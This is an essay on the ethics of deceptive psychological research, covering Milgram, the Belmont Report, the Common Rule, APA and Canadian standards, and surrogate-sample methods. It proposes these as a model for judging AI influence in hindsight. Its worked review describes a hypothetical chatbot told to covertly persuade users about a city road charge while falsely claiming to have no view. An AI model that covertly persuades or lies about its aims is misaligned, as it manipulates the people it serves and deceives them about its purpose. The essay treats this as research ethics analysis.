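# Deception and debriefing in research on people as a model for judging AI influence in hindsight

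## What a deceptive study is, and what it means to endorse an influence in hindsight

Some psychological research depends on misleading participants. Researchers give them a false account of the study, watch what they do, and tell them the truth afterwards. American psychologists and regulators worked out most of their rules for such research in the 1960s and 1970s, and one set of experiments at Yale University did much to prompt them.

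In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, the psychologist Stanley Milgram (1963) described how forty men from in and around New Haven answered a newspaper advertisement or a letter and came to the laboratory, for $4.50, to help with what they believed was a study of memory and learning. Each met a supposed second volunteer, who was really a 47-year-old accountant working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips had the word "Teacher" on them, so the real volunteer always got that role, and the accountant was strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist.

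The teacher was told to test the learner on word pairs and, after each wrong answer, to press the next switch on a generator with 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts. The generator was fake, but each teacher first received a real 45-volt shock to make it convincing. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and fell silent after 315. When a teacher balked, the experimenter used four set phrases in order, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Twenty-six of the 40 teachers continued to 450 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and three had uncontrollable laughing fits. Each session ended with what Milgram called "interview and dehoax," which consisted of questions about the experience, a friendly reconciliation with the learner, and an effort to calm the participant down.

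Most participants in the wider series of experiments did not hear the truth at that point. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, draws on work in Milgram's archive and reports that only people in the last six of the 24 versions got a full and honest account. The earlier participants, about 600 people, apparently heard that the labels on the machine applied to mice and small rats, and that the learner had suffered less than he seemed to. They left believing they had given a man real shocks. Milgram was afraid that word would get round New Haven. One participant later checked the obituaries to find out whether he had helped to kill the learner.

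Most participants in psychology's best-known deceptive study were told one false story and then another. Anyone who wants to know whether participants accepted their treatment has to find out what they knew when they answered.

### The basic terms

Informed consent is free agreement to take part in research, with an understanding of what it involves. Under the US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a researcher must normally tell people beforehand what the research is for, how long it will last, what will happen, what the foreseeable risks are, and that they can stop at any time without penalty. Milgram's volunteers had agreed to take part, but they thought the study was about memory.

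Deception means deliberately causing participants to believe something false about a study. Incomplete disclosure means leaving out information without stating anything false. Brown University's guidance to researchers gives examples of each. Researchers deceive participants if they tell them they did badly on a task regardless of how they did, or warn them of pain when no painful procedure is planned. An example of incomplete disclosure is giving participants a timed puzzle to measure their frustration, without mentioning that nobody can finish it.

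Most people who get a timed puzzle will assume that it has a solution, so failing to tell them that it has none can leave them with a belief as false as a lie would. Researchers still mostly reserve the word "deception" for lies. According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, a consensus across disciplines counts explicit false information as deception, but not silence about hypotheses or about the range of experimental conditions. That may be a sensible way to judge a researcher's honesty, but it is less useful for judging an influence, since an omission can sway a person as much as a lie can.

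Deceptions also differ in what they falsify. *Deception methods in psychology* (1995), a survey of four years of a leading journal, sorted the methods into groups such as bogus devices or roles, false purposes and false feedback. Milgram combined a bogus device, a bogus role and a false purpose.

An institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, must approve research on people before it starts. The philosopher C. D. Herrera (2001), in *Ethics, Deception, and 'Those Milgram Experiments'*, describes how psychologists usually first persuade the board that a study's benefits justify its risks, then make roughly the same case to prospective participants. In a deceptive study, only the board sees the real design. The board can grant an alteration of consent, which lets the researcher omit or change parts of the normal consent process, if the study meets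 certain conditions. One is that it poses minimal risk, meaning no more than that of ordinary life or routine examinations.

Debriefing means telling participants after the study what the researchers hid or falsified, and why. In *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, the ethicist Sungwoo Um (2024) quotes a list of its purposes: to correct participants' false beliefs, to deal with their distress, to justify the deception to them, and to let them withdraw their data. Milgram's early participants received some help with their distress, but the debriefing did very little to serve the other purposes.

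### Why some studies cannot announce what they do

If Milgram had told his volunteers that he wanted to see how long they would go on hurting a man on a stranger's orders, and that the man would feel nothing, he would have had nothing to observe. Herrera notes that psychologists call participants who know too much "reactive", because their knowledge changes the behaviour under study. Um compares this with a biopsy, which works just as well when the patient knows exactly what it involves and has agreed to it. But a lie usually doesn't work on someone who already knows what it will be.

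The same problem arises in studies that involve no staging. Albert Reiss, in a paper for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Appendix to Belmont Report*, gave the example of research on child-rearing. If an investigator tells parents that the aim is to find out whether they are punitive or permissive, racist or liberal, they are unlikely to give valid answers and may not consent to take part.

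Researchers can rely too heavily on this argument. Um points to drug trials in which researchers tell everyone they are getting the active medicine but give half of them a sugar pill. The researchers could instead say that the pill may be either the medicine or a sugar pill, and ask people whether they would take it on those terms. This avoids the lie, and the comparison should still be valid because nobody knows which pill they have.

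Even Milgram's study may not have needed all of its deception. In an undated note that Russell quotes, Milgram imagined a version in which a volunteer, fully warned about the pain, would accept $100 to receive real shocks. He guessed that the overall results would hardly change. If he was right, the lie about the shocks served to spare the learner and wasn't needed to measure obedience. The study would still have had to hide its purpose, because a teacher who knew it was about obedience would monitor his own behavior.

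### From Milgram to the federal rules

Deception was rare in American social psychology into the 1930s. *The rise and fall of deception in social psychology and personality research*, a review of journals from 1921 to 1994, found that its use grew slowly and irregularly until the 1950s, then increased markedly up to the 1970s. Deception remains common. In *Deceiving subjects*, an undated trade-press article, a researcher named Benham says that 40 to 50 percent of articles in social psychology's leading journals use some form of it.

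Some of the early work was brutal. In a 1964 study described in an article in The Psychologist, researchers told alcoholic volunteers that they were testing a possible treatment, then injected them with a drug that briefly paralysed their breathing. Many thought they were dying. But according to the same article, Milgram's project, perhaps more than any other, pushed psychologists to write their own standards.

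The most influential attack on Milgram's experiment came from a fellow psychologist, Diana Baumrind. In *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, Baumrind (1964) argued that participants have the right to expect some concern for their welfare from the psychologist. According to the Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she quoted Milgram's detached descriptions of trembling and groaning men. On this view, researchers remain responsible for what happens to people who volunteer, and social psychology studies lack the life-saving results that sometimes justify risk in medicine.

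Baumrind also objected to what Herrera reports as "inflicted insight", meaning that participants learned, without asking to, that they would hurt someone on command. This is a problem for anyone who expects debriefing to repair the damage, because an honest debriefing relieves a participant of the fear that he injured a man but not of the knowledge that he was willing to.

Milgram replied that nobody had expected such extreme tension. Russell does not believe this, with reason, because Milgram's research proposal of January 1961 had predicted "extreme tension" in some participants. Herrera instead doubts the critics. Decades of studies, as Herrera reads them, had found that participants give deception only passing concern, and the critics had little evidence of harm. The debate needed detailed testimony from participants, which review boards might require researchers to collect at the debriefing.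 Milgram had begun collecting it with a follow-up survey. But if Baumrind is right about what a researcher owes a participant, favourable testimony does not settle the matter.

Congress took up research on people more generally with the National Research Act of July 1974, which set up a national commission to identify the basic ethical principles for such research. The commission met monthly for nearly four years and held a four-day meeting in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center. Baumrind wrote one of its background papers, on consent in research involving deception. The commission's Belmont Report appeared in April 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

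The commissioners named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing no harm, and weighing benefits against risks) and justice. They derived informed consent from respect for persons. When a study could not reveal everything, they thought it was often sufficient to tell people that some features would stay hidden until the end. They accepted incomplete disclosure only if the research required it, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was an adequate plan for debriefing. They also warned against confusing disclosure that would ruin a study with disclosure that would only inconvenience the investigator.

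That passage is about incomplete disclosure and does not mention outright lying, but the commissioners did write that researchers should always answer direct questions truthfully. Milgram's experimenter broke this rule each time he answered a worried teacher's question about harm to the learner by saying that the shocks might be painful.

Federal regulations on research with people date from 1974 and developed into the Common Rule, which many US departments share. The departments published the current version, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Federal Register that January, partly to deal more thoroughly with behavioural and social science. When a board alters the consent requirements, researchers must give participants "additional pertinent information" afterwards, whenever appropriate, though the rule's section on consent does not use the word "debriefing".

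### Judging an influence afterwards

Hindsight endorsement is a person's approval of an influence on them after they learn how it worked. A debriefed participant can give or refuse it. They were influenced by something they did not fully understand at the time, perhaps a false test score or a rigged draw. Now that they understand it, they can say whether they mind. Research deception is a precedent for judging other hidden influences because it has this structure, and because researchers have decades of practice at explaining a deception to participants and asking what they think of it.

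AI assistants raise the question on a much larger scale. Their answers shape users' beliefs through the facts they include and how they frame them, and users often do not notice this influence at the time.

Um would object to treating an approving answer as consent. After a debriefing, a participant can understand, forgive or put up with the deception, but can no longer decline to take part. A lack of complaint also doesn't prove that no wrong was done, because a person with very low self-respect may not complain about anything. Both points seem correct, and they show that endorsement cannot turn a deception into something the person permitted. But endorsement still has some value as evidence, and once an influence has happened, it is hard to find better evidence than the informed view of the person who underwent it.

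Before a deceptive study begins, a researcher or review board has to predict whether people would object if they were told about the deception. Such predictions can be badly wrong. Milgram described his whole experiment to 14 Yale students and asked how many people in 100 would continue to the last switch. Their average answer was 1.2, and the true figure was 65. The students were predicting obedience rather than objections, but the size of their error is a reason for caution. Even a good prediction is about people in general. Um argues that if one participant turns out to mind very much, it is no answer to tell them that most people would not have.

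Only the people who were influenced can say whether they object once they know, and their verdict is only as good as the debriefing that came before it. A participant who had heard only the story about mice and rats would have been judging shocks that never happened.

Approving of an influence in hindsight does not undo its effect. Someone may forgive a researcher for giving them a false test score and still think that they are bad at the task. Psychologists call this perseverance, the survival of a belief after the person learns that its basis was false. Perseverance can also distort the person's judgment of the influence. If an influence has made someone trust its source more, they will tend to approve of the influence, and a debriefing that leaves the extra trust in place has not yet produced an informed view.

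## How a review board decides whether a study may deceive

Under the Common Rule (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018), an IRB has at least five members, including at least one who works mainly outside the sciences and at least one who has no other connection with the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information but may not take part in the review. A majority of the members present must normally approve a study. But if the study poses minimal risk and fits a category on a government list, the chair or one experienced reviewer can approve it alone, even if it involves deception.

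A review board must weigh the risks to participants against any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy. For example, a board reviewing a study of political persuasion should not consider how a campaign might use the findings.

A deceptive study needs an alteration of consent as well.

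### The five findings

Before granting an alteration, the board must make and document five findings, which appear at 45 CFR 46.116(f)(3):

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the research without the alteration.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information or biospecimens, the researchers could not practicably do it with unidentifiable ones.
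4. The alteration "will not adversely affect the rights and welfare of the subjects".
5. Whenever appropriate, participants will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

The word "deception" is not in the list. A board makes the same findings whether researchers withhold one hypothesis or lie to every participant about the study's purpose, so a lot depends on how the board interprets those findings.

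The regulation does not specify whose daily life sets the standard for minimal risk. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization* uses the average person's, not the participant's. On that reading, a researcher cannot justify a larger risk by recruiting people whose lives are already dangerous.

A study can lie to participants without going over the limit. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* looked at deceptive task instructions, false feedback and unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter. Only the unprofessional behaviour harmed participants' mood or their trust in psychological researchers. A board should therefore look at what the lie puts people through. A board that knew how much tension Milgram's experiment caused could not have found it within the limit.

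The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) tells its researchers that the finding on practicability depends on whether they could do the research at all if they had to get full consent. Researchers sometimes misread it as a question about how much trouble it would be to get consent. A study can qualify even when consent would be easy to get, if asking for full consent would threaten the validity of the results. The finding also concerns the particular alteration that the researcher has requested. If a study tells participants three false things and needs only one of them, the board has no basis for allowing the other two.

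The finding on identifiable information rarely determines whether a board approves a laboratory study. It matters more when people type freely into a computer, because they may mention their name or employer. Information counts as identifiable if the investigator knows, or could readily find out, whose it is.

The finding on rights and welfare is the vaguest of the five, and the regulation defines neither word. Welfare overlaps with minimal risk, so the finding would be largely redundant unless rights added something, and the obvious candidate is the right to refuse to take part. Every alteration of consent interferes with that right to some extent, so the finding can't forbid every omission. A workable reading is that a deception leaves the right more or less intact if the truth would not have changed the person's decision to take part. The regulation does not say this, but it is hard to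 see what else a board could usefully ask for this finding.

Boards have some discretion over debriefing because participants must be given information afterwards only "whenever appropriate." Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* gives the example of people whom researchers selected because of a negative characteristic. Telling them so might hurt them more than the deception did, and the researcher can skip the debriefing only if the board agrees that it would.

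Under 46.116(f)(2), a board may alter specific elements of consent, such as the statement of purpose, but not the general requirements in 46.116(a). One of these is that people receive the information "a reasonable person would want to have" in order to decide whether to participate. Read literally, this bars a board from altering a consent form to hide any such information. Yet under 46.116(f)(1), a board that makes the same five findings may waive consent altogether, including the general requirements. So a board that can't approve a misleading consent form may be able to approve a study with no consent form. Probably no one intended this. The sensible course is for boards to apply the reasonable-person standard to whatever a deceptive form leaves out.

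Someone checking a past decision should start with the board's minutes, which must include the votes, the basis for any changes the board required, and a summary of disputed issues. The institution must keep a study's records for at least three years after the study ends. A ticked checklist without reasons is poor evidence that anyone considered the deception.

### The exemption for people who agree to deception in advance

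Some deceptive studies don't need the five findings, because the Common Rule, at 46.104(d)(3), exempts research on "benign behavioral interventions." Participants must be adults who agree in advance to the intervention and the data collection. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm, and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Data can come only from what participants say, write or enter, or from audiovisual recording. The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions, for example by recording the answers anonymously.

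If the researchers will deceive people about the nature or purposes of the research, the exemption applies only when those people know beforehand that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding" these things, and agree on that basis. This is called authorized deception, because researchers get participants' agreement to be misled about something, without saying what. US regulations thus already recognise it, but as a way to avoid most of the review, not as something a board must require.

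In 2017 a committee that advises HHS on research protections published ten questions for applying the exemption, with examples. It took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. In one example, customers booking a restaurant table by phone agree to fill in a survey after their meal. The researchers tell all of them that some aspects of the research will stay hidden until the end, and randomly assign some to see a suggested service charge. The committee considered this study exempt. It refused the exemption to a study in which students use a simulated dating app and a member of the research team, posing as a prospective date, rejects each of them. These students are also warned that the researchers are holding something back, but the warning does not make up for the shame and humiliation that many would probably feel at both the rejection and the debriefing.

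The committee was more lenient about a third study, in which business students browse a social media site or a news site and then try to solve a word puzzle that has no solution. It judged the study exempt as long as the students had agreed to participate and the data were anonymous, and did not mention any warning. This seems wrong under the text of the exemption, which requires a warning for people who are unaware of the nature of the research as well as for people whom the researchers mislead about it. The students do not know that the puzzle is insoluble, which is a fairly central fact about the study.

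The exemption has another weakness for anyone interested in hindsight endorsement, because it doesn't require debriefing. The committee only advised researchers to consider debriefing "as appropriate", so a researcher could get people's permission to mislead them and never tell them what the deception was.

### How the psychologists' code and the Canadian policy differ

American psychologists also work under the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), whose Standard 8.07 covers deception. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* reproduces the standard. Under 8.07(a), psychologists may use deception only if the study's significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and effective alternatives without deception are not feasible. Under 8.07(b), they may not deceive prospective participants about research reasonably expected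 to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

Under the Common Rule, an IRB weighs a study's value against its risks, so a study of little value can pass if its lie is harmless. Standard 8.07(a) of the American Psychological Association's ethics code goes further. It requires the study's value to justify the deception itself, even when the deception is harmless.

The APA may drop that requirement in the current revision of its code. Standard 7.06 in the December 2024 draft of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* would allow deception when researchers cannot achieve the value of the research by other methods. It does not require that value to be significant or to justify the deception, so a trivial study would qualify if it could not be done otherwise. The draft would keep the ban on deception where pain or severe distress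 is foreseeable. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that the task force in charge had received more than 2,650 comments on the draft, including some from 66 groups, and planned to publish another version. The revision was still under way according to the American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for its August 2026 convention, so Standard 8.07 remained in force.

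Canada's national policy, the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*, covers alterations to consent requirements in article 3.7A and debriefing in article 3.7B. Under article 3.7A, a research ethics board must be satisfied that the risk is minimal, the alteration is unlikely to harm participants' welfare, the researchers could not properly answer their question if they had to get prior consent, they have defined the precise nature and extent of the alteration, and any plan for debriefing follows article 3.7B. The 2022 edition appears to be current, as the Panel's news page listed new guidance on research in public emergencies in May 2026 but no later edition.

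The Canadian policy resembles the American one but is stricter about whether deception is necessary and about what happens afterwards. "Impracticable" means hardship that jeopardizes the research, not just inconvenience, and if a design with fuller disclosure would achieve the aims, the researchers must use it. A researcher who wants to skip the debriefing must show that it would be impossible, impracticable or inappropriate. Researchers must also report to the board any concerns about the project's conduct that participants raise at the debriefing. A Canadian board can therefore learn that it misjudged a deception, whereas the Common Rule guarantees this only if the complaint amounts to an unanticipated problem involving risk.

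The Canadian policy is looser about the effect of the deception. The American board must find that the alteration *will not* adversely affect rights and welfare, while the Canadian board must find only that it is *unlikely* to adversely affect welfare. Article 3.7A does not mention rights at this point. Most boards cannot honestly meet the American standard, because they are making a prediction about strangers. The Canadian standard requires a more realistic prediction, but it leaves out people who are not harmed and still object.

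### Where the question "would they have agreed?" appears

Neither the five American findings nor article 3.7A includes the most natural test of a deception, which is whether the participants would have agreed had they known the truth. Some university guidance does include it. Brandeis, for instance, tells its researchers that deception is generally not allowed if the participant would have refused when fully informed. Brandeis added this local rule to a list of criteria that otherwise follows the federal one fairly closely.

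The APA's code once included something similar. Its older principles, reproduced in Fresno State's *The Ethical Principles*, required investigators to tell participants about everything that might reasonably be expected to influence their willingness to participate. Investigators who withheld any of this had to take additional safeguards. A separate principle from 1982 allowed deception if the study's value justified it and no alternative was available. Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a commentary on that principle, points out a remaining problem, which is that people might have chosen not to take part if they had known the truth.

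In 1992 the APA turned this concern into a prohibition. Standard 6.15(b) of that year's code barred psychologists from ever deceiving participants about anything significant that "would affect their willingness to participate". Its examples were discomfort, emotional unpleasantness and risks to the body. This is tougher than the Brandeis rule, which would allow researchers to hide a fact that a person would count against the study, as long as the person would still have agreed to take part. A strict reading of 6.15(b) would forbid that deception.

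In 2002 the APA replaced its 1992 standard, 6.15(b), which depended on what participants cared about, with the present 8.07(b), which depends on two kinds of harm, physical pain and severe emotional distress. The standard no longer covers discomfort, less severe unpleasant emotions, or any reason for refusing that has nothing to do with suffering. Someone who would never knowingly help a particular sponsor, or let a stranger try to change their political opinions, had some protection under the 1992 wording but has none under 8.07(b).

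The new standard may be stricter in one respect. Under 6.15(b), a researcher who was honest about a painful procedure could still deceive people about something else. Read literally, 8.07(b) forbids any deception about painful research, which would rule out experiments where researchers tell volunteers that an inert cream will dull the pain of a heated probe. The APA probably didn't mean to go that far.

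The current consent standard, in LibreTexts' *APA Code of Ethics*, still requires psychologists to tell people about foreseeable factors that may influence their willingness to participate, such as risks, discomfort or adverse effects. But for deception it refers to Standard 8.07, whose only absolute limit concerns pain and distress. The 2024 draft of the deception standard does not restore the older test based on willingness to participate.

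### Authorized deception and the worry about spoiled results

David Wendler and Franklin Miller, bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, restored the test in a 2004 proposal called *Deception in the Pursuit of Science*. Their proposal allows deception only if it is necessary and the study's value justifies it. Researchers must not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. They must also tell people in advance that the study involves deception, get their agreement, and explain the deception afterwards.

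People differ in how much they mind deception, so warning them in advance lets those who mind a great deal stay away, without anyone having to guess who they are. The warning also means the researcher has been open about using deception. At the debriefing, participants learn the details of something they had already accepted in outline.

An obvious objection is that people can give only limited consent to a deception they know nothing about. A person may agree to be misled and picture a harmless trick with a puzzle, when the researchers plan to tell them that they failed an intelligence test. Wendler and Miller's rule about willingness is meant to address this, and the warning would be much weaker without it. The warning's wording also matters. The restaurant customers in the advisory committee's example heard only that certain aspects would come out later. That prepares people for an omission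 but not for a lie, so someone who discovered a lie could fairly complain that they hadn't been warned.

Researchers mostly worry that people who expect a trick will look for it and behave differently. Martin and Katz (2010) tested this with an experiment on placebo pain relief. They told some participants during the consent process that the study involved deception, and the placebo effect was no smaller than in participants who were not warned. This is a good test because a placebo depends on belief, so one might expect a general warning to weaken it.

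The evidence on suspicion is more mixed. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, a paper on experimental economics, describes 1967 work by Stricker and colleagues on conformity, the tendency to agree with unreasonable propositions because others do. Participants who admitted suspecting deception conformed less than those who said they suspected nothing. The paper also cites two studies from the 1990s in which people who had been deceived expected to be more suspicious in future. A Psychonomic Society article with the same title describes a different study, which compared suspicious and unsuspicious participants across several tasks and samples. None of the overall comparisons showed a clear effect, and a follow-up analysis found that suspicion was more than 30 times as likely to have no effect as to have one.

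Neither line of research settles whether a warning would spoil a study, because suspecting a trick is different from hearing about one from the researcher. In the conformity research, resisting the group may also have made people more willing to say afterwards that they had seen through the trick. The evidence is too weak to justify a general refusal to warn participants. It is weakest for studies of social influence, but suspicion seems most likely to matter there, so a researcher in that field who says a warning would ruin the study may be right. A board should ask for evidence from the task the study will use.

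### A worked review: a chatbot with a hidden aim

Suppose a federally funded university team wants to know how far a chatbot can shift people's opinions when they don't realise it is trying to. The team recruits 600 adults online to "test a chatbot that explains local issues". Each participant spends twenty minutes discussing with it whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Half get a chatbot instructed to win them over to the charge, and half get one instructed to stay neutral. If asked, both chatbots reply that they have no view. Participants rate the charge before the conversation, straight after it and a month later, and then the team explains everything. These people have at least volunteered for research, unlike the Reddit users in the University of Zurich's covert study of AI persuasion.

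A board could have read the four set phrases of Milgram's experimenter in advance, but a chatbot composes its replies as it goes, so this board can read only the chatbot's instructions. Even before the board reaches the first finding, this makes it hard to define the precise nature and extent of the alteration, as the Canadian policy requires. The board should ask for trial conversations, an instruction that the chatbot may use only true statements about the charge, and a plan to check real conversations while the study is running.

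The board can find that the study poses minimal risk if the chatbot only slightly changes people's opinions about a road charge and the study doesn't run shortly before a local vote on the charge. Advertisers and canvassers try to change people's minds every day, and a slightly altered opinion about a road charge is a small harm by that standard. This finding would be much harder to justify if the chatbot were talking people into stopping a medicine.

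**Practicability.** The board should first ask whether an honest design would work. The team could tell everyone that some versions of the chatbot try to change people's minds, that others don't, and that they won't know which they have. Canadian policy does not count this kind of blind assignment as an alteration of consent in clinical trials, provided participants know their chances of getting each treatment. But people who had read such a notice would be on their guard, and the team wants to study people who aren't. If that is the research question, the team has to hide the study's aim. The board should still strike out the chatbot's false claim to have no view, because the chatbot could instead decline to discuss its instructions, and the team could analyse separately the few people who ask.

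**Identifiable information.** The team has to match each person's ratings over a month, which it can do with a random code. It should remove names and other personal details from the conversations. It has to keep the code until the deadline for withdrawing data has passed, so that it can tell whose data to delete.

**Information afterwards.** Debriefing is clearly appropriate here, but the month's delay is a problem. During that month, participants may repeat the chatbot's arguments to friends or sign a petition without knowing that anyone tried to persuade them. Debriefing them straight after the conversation would spoil the last survey. Unless the team can show that the study's main purpose is to measure the lasting effect, the board should require the team to drop that survey and debrief participants on the day of the conversation.

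**Rights and welfare.** The hardest finding to make is that the deception will not adversely affect anyone's rights. The volunteers agreed to try out something that explains local issues, and the team used the session to try to change their political opinions. Some of them wouldn't care, but others would object strongly to any hidden attempt to do this, even one that failed. The board cannot work out how many would object by discussing it, yet it still has to make the finding. The reasonable-person standard makes this harder, because a reasonable person might well want to know that a chatbot had instructions to persuade them.

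The study passes the current APA standard, 8.07(b), because nobody would expect a chat about road charges to cause severe distress. It would probably have failed the old version, 6.15(b), because its hidden persuasive aim is a significant aspect of the study that would affect some people's willingness to take part.

The best fix is authorized deception, with an honest statement of the topic. The consent form would tell people that they will discuss a political question about their city with a chatbot, and that the researchers will mislead them about the purpose of the conversation and tell them the truth as soon as it ends. Anyone who dislikes deception or doesn't want researchers involved in their politics can then decline. Both groups read the same form, so the comparison between them stays fair, but the warning may make everyone warier and the measured effect smaller. The team could estimate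 both changes in a pilot on a harmless topic, such as which of two films to watch, by warning only half the participants.

The team would do better to stay with the full board, although these changes might qualify the study for the exemption for benign interventions. The exemption would not require the team to debrief anyone, and the team has some reason to think people will find covert political persuasion offensive.

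Even with the revised form, board members can only guess whether people who agree to an unspecified deception would also have agreed to this one. The team can find out more by describing the whole design, including the hidden aim, to people like the future participants and asking whether they would mind.

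## Predicting whether participants would object

There are three ways to find out whether anyone would mind the road-charge chatbot's hidden aim. The board's members could rely on their own judgement. The team could ask a surrogate sample, which is a group of people like the future participants. Or the team could run a small pilot, in which it deceives a few dozen people, debriefs them and asks what they thought of the deception.

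### The board's own judgement

Board members can give an opinion at once, without anyone lying to a volunteer, and they may remember complaints about similar studies. But they know more about research than most participants do, so their own reactions may be poor predictors of participants' reactions.

Older research suggests that ethics boards overestimate how much participants would object. Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* lists studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which college students were less critical of practices such as deception and invasion of privacy than psychologists, faculty and members of ethics committees were. If that is still true, a board that relies on its own reactions will reject some deceptions that participants would have tolerated.

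In *Ethical judgments of deception in psychological research*, Ascheman (2013) asked 212 undergraduate research participants and 189 psychological researchers to judge twelve short descriptions of published deceptive studies. The two groups gave equivalent ratings to eight of them, and where they differed, the researchers were, if anything, slightly more favourable. More than 80 percent of the participants supported a general notice that a study might involve deception, but a smaller share of the researchers did. *What is considered deception in experimental economics*, a survey of 788 researchers and 445 students, also found that the two groups had different attitudes to some questionable practices.

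All of this concerns group averages, so a board could match the participants' average opinion exactly and still not know that one person in twenty would have walked out. The researchers are in a worse position to judge than the board. Clarke points out in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* that they have an interest in getting people to take part and may not know what those people's interests are.

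### Asking a surrogate sample

In *Anticipating Informed Consent: An Empirical Approach* (1973), the psychologist Ellen Berscheid and colleagues made an early case that researchers could measure consent. Michaels and Oetting (1979) took up the same problem with 150 students. Surrogates can be told everything that has to be kept from the real participants, so nobody has to lie to them. They can't take part in the study afterwards, and ideally they don't discuss it with anyone who might.

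In the best-known surrogate study, Fisher and Fyrberg (1994) had college students read summaries of three published experiments that used deception. In one, the experimenters told 90 undergraduates that they would take part in a taped interview. As each student put their belongings on a table, a researcher posing as another student coughed to distract them, and a colleague pulled a hidden string that tipped a cup of coloured water into a tote bag. The bag held either papers or an expensive camera. The researchers secretly filmed how the student reacted.

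Most of the students in Fisher and Fyrberg's 1994 study thought the experiments were important and that the researchers were right to run them. They also expected at least half of the participants to feel embarrassed and annoyed when they learned the truth. Lasser, Ryser and colleagues asked a new generation of students the same questions in *Contemporary College Students' Attitudes about Deception in Research* (2020). *Participant partners*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records the result as mixed and lists no other attempt to replicate the study. A board should therefore be wary of citing the 1994 results as evidence of what people think now, and even more wary of applying them to a kind of deception that nobody had thought of then.

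In *Empirical Assessment of the Ethics of the Bogus Pipeline* (2001), Aguinis and Henle applied the same method to a single technique. In a bogus pipeline study, researchers use a fake machine to persuade people that false answers can be detected, so that they will be more honest about such things as smoking or racial attitudes. Aguinis and Henle tested their materials on 40 students, then gave each of 180 others one of six summaries of published studies, with 30 students per summary.

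Seventy-two percent of the students said the study they had read about should have gone ahead. But on average, they thought people would be less willing to join if they knew what was coming. On a scale from 1 (much less willing) to 7 (much more willing), the average rating was 3.3 if people knew about the deception, 2.9 if they knew about the lie detector and 2.3 if they knew they might be embarrassed.

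Aguinis and Henle read their results generously when they concluded that potential participants see the technique as useful and ethical. More than a quarter of the students thought the study should not have happened, and many of the others evidently approved of research they thought people would rather avoid. Devries (2001) found something similar when 92 undergraduates rated four classic deceptive studies. They generally believed the studies were worth doing, but around 20 percent objected to the burden on participants.

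### What a pilot adds

People in a pilot have experienced the deception, so they do not have to imagine it. A surrogate who reads about the tote bag knows from the start that the spill is a trick and can't feel what it is like to believe they have ruined a stranger's camera. Surrogates might be at an even greater disadvantage with the road-charge chatbot, because few people can tell from a description how persuasive they would find a conversation.

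The obvious drawback of a pilot is that the team has to deceive people to find out whether it may deceive people. Aguinis and Henle refused to do this because they thought it would be unethical to expose students to the bogus pipeline while critics were warning that it might be harmful. They suggested that later researchers, with the survey results in hand, should test it on real participants. It would be sensible for a board to require the same order, with the survey first, because a pilot is unnecessary if many surrogates object.

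A pilot also depends on people being frank with researchers who have just admitted lying to them. The students in Aguinis and Henle's survey expected only a few of the upset participants to tell the experimenter. Someone outside the team should collect the answers, preferably anonymously.

Researchers usually define deception by what the experimenter did, but Hertwig and Ortmann suggest that it could instead be defined by whether participants feel misled after a full debriefing. They knew of no attempt to do this. Besides counting objections in its pilot, the chatbot team could try this definition by asking participants, before anything else, whether they felt misled and about what. Participants might complain about something the team had never thought of as deceptive, such as the way the chatbot agreed with them before it disagreed.

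### How well the predictions match real reactions

The direct test would be to describe a study to one group, run it on another group from the same population, and ask both groups the same questions. Neither Fisher and Fyrberg nor Aguinis and Henle did this. Aguinis and Henle concede that their students might have answered differently if they had taken part, but do not consider this a major threat to their conclusions. It is a fairly serious problem for a board, which wants to know how the people in the study would respond.

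Indirect evidence suggests that surrogates expect more distress than participants report. In a 1981 study by Smith that Aguinis and Henle cite, 2.8 percent of participants who had been deceived had a negative experience, compared with 5.9 percent of those who had not. The experiment on deceptive instructions and false feedback supports the same conclusion, since it found no harm to mood or trust.

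But Hertwig and Ortmann describe exceptions. In a 1983 experiment by Allen, only the deceived participants rated the experiment as worthless, were annoyed by it and would not have recommended it to a friend. In another, by Finney, people who had gone through a deceptive conformity test were more depressed, hostile and anxious than people who had not, but they were still willing to take part in psychological research. Hertwig and Ortmann call the overall evidence on resentment mixed, partly because "deception" covers such different treatments.

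So a board has no correction factor to apply to a surrogate sample's answers. If surrogates do overestimate distress, a low objection rate among them is reassuring. But the evidence that they do comes from comparing studies that asked different questions, and it concerns only distress. A person who feels no distress can still object to what the researchers did.

### Choices that change the answer

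Aguinis and Henle used undergraduates as surrogates because most bogus pipeline studies use undergraduates. This was reasonable for five of their six summaries, but the sixth described a study of smoking among children aged 13 and 14, so the students were guessing about people unlike themselves. The students expected the children to be more uncomfortable than adults. The chatbot team is recruiting adults online, so it should draw its surrogates from the same website, with the same advertisement and pay, and make sure they include people who drive into the city every day.

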